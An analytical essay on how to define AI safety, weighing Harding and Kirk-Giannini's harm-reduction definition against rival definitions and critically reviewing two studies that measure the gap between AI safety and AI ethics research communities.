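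Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their own definition of AI safety with two others. They judge each definition by whether it explains why the research that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

One definition of AI safety centers on catastrophe, especially catastrophe caused by future systems. Critics of this definition object that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for making a model resist attacks, or for understanding its internal workings, apply to small harms as much as large ones. These harms can also share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text.

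They also expect a field defined by catastrophe to do less good. If two teams ran nearly the same experiment on a current model and only one added a paragraph about superintelligence, only that team's paper would count as safety research. Yet the added paragraph rests on an unproven assumption that results from today's models will carry over to future ones. Experts on present harms would lose their place in policy discussions, and companies could talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation now.

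The other definition makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline behind hazard analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that if this means only that both fields try to prevent harm, it adds nothing to their own definition. If it means that safety research must use engineering methods, it leaves out standard topics such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them. This objection works against that strict version, but someone can recommend hazard analysis for hiring tools, as Dobbe does for AI systems generally, without claiming that nothing else is safety research.

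Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that their definition leaves out some questions, such as those about power and legitimacy, which "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". The same is true of transparency, if people are owed an explanation whether or not it prevents harm, and of accountability, which is mainly about justice for people a system has already harmed. In a footnote they add that safety research generally assumes that an outcome is harmful and that the harm can be measured, so work that questions those assumptions often falls outside the field.

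The concession excludes much of the debate about discrimination from AI safety. Thomas and colleagues' method for keeping the errors for men and women within a limit is safety research on this definition, because it takes the limit as given. The argument between ProPublica and Northpointe over which errors ought to be equal largely falls outside the definition. Narayanan's question of whether courts should use risk scores at all is partly about legitimacy, because it concerns who may lock people up and on what grounds. The complaint of the Dutch parents who couldn't find out what they had done wrong is also about legitimacy, although they suffered a lot of harm as well. The philosophers' view therefore includes the technical study of bias in AI safety but excludes much of the political criticism, and some of the critics would probably prefer to be excluded.

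### Does a field need a narrower subject?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field covering every harm from AI need not neglect the worst ones, because work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. A community that judges projects by the harm they prevent would still put this work first if it reduced more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case they think the field would be safer if it spent less on it.

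The reply assumes that the community can compare such projects. A study of face recognition can show how many errors a repair removes, but nobody can measure how much a paper on power-seeking agents lowers the risk of human extinction. People who disagree about that risk would disagree about nearly every grant. The reply also tilts its comparison towards the broad field by describing it as one that ranks projects only by expected reduction in harm. Real fields also follow fashion, prestige and whatever their reviewers know how to assess, and a broad definition wouldn't stop that.

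Even if someone should compare all these harms, that doesn't mean one field should study them all. A health ministry has to divide money between heart disease and cancer, but specialists in the two don't need the same conferences. Research on discrimination needs people who know employment law and the history of lending, while research on deceptive models needs people who can inspect a neural network. A narrower field can train such people and judge their work more easily. This is a good reason for separate specialities, but not for reserving the word "safety" for one of them, because the word affects who gets invited when a government asks for advice.

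Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that the same venues publish both ethics and safety research, that AI companies merge their ethics and safety teams, and that funders stop requiring a link to catastrophe. The advice to funders seems the easiest to accept, since nobody has to change speciality. Merging teams is riskier, because if one manager is responsible for both bias and catastrophe and has a launch next month, work on one of them may stop.

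### How separate are the two research communities?

How much any of this would change depends on how little the two groups work together now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure this from who co-writes papers. They took 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them to 6,442, first with lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then with a check by a language model. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it had keywords from only one list, and as mixed if it had keywords from both. They classified each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers.

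Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. If authors chose partners at random from two camps of the same sizes, about half of the partnerships would stay within a camp. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels and rewired the network many times, and none of the randomised versions produced a figure as high.

The 83.1 per cent figure appears to count only two camps, although 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network (those with at least two papers) were mixed. Two other percentages in the study suggest this. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. If there were 100 ties between safety authors, these percentages would imply 36 ties between the camps and 77 between ethics authors. That puts 177 of 213 ties, or 83.1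 per cent, within a camp. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the figure covers fewer than half of the authors in the network.

Other results in the study also suggest a milder separation than the word "schism" in its abstract implies. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors were connected, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was nearly as high with shuffled labels, at 52.9 per cent. Most research networks probably depend on a few prolific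 people in this way.

The method is also limited because co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom, and the study leaves out preprints, where a lot of safety research appears. The results also depend heavily on the choice of keywords. "Human feedback" is a safety term and "hate speech" an ethics term, so a paper on using human feedback to reduce hate speech would be classified as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also write that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, but the January 2025 edition they cite had a whole section on bias. Their criticism fits the edition published two months after their paper much better.

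Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers contain rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it integrated the two fields' ideas. They then sorted the papers into four groups by whether each score was high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2).

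| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48 per cent compared with 0.34 per cent). Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field, though usually only in passing.

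"Disengagement" is a misleading name for the largest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but any paper with two low scores gets the label. Someone who measures how well a speech recogniser handles an accent has no reason to discuss loss of control, so leaving it out isn't a refusal. The figure shows that most papers keep to their own subject, which is probably true of any two neighbouring fields.

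A figure like 95.4 per cent also makes the scores look more certain than they are. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, including 100 from the disengaged group. Their agreement with the model was initially modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final figures don't come from independent judgements. A few dozen wrongly scored papers could also double or halve one of the rare groups.

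In the study, discrimination, exclusion and toxicity appeared as a risk in 35 per cent of disengaged papers and in 42 to 50 per cent of papers in the other three groups. Methods for making systems fairer appeared in 30 per cent of disengaged papers and 18 to 25 per cent of the rest. Papers that discuss the other field therefore seem more likely than disengaged papers to mention discrimination but less likely to include technical methods for reducing it, though the differences weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

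Neither study measures whether the separation does any damage, and the case for merging the fields depends on evidence that it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that keeping the communities apart may preserve useful differences in approach, and recommend that researchers work together on particular problems rather than merge the fields. One of their examples shows how separation could hurt people. Methods that reduce toxic output from language models can also bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would record an improvement and miss the bias unless someone also tested for discrimination.
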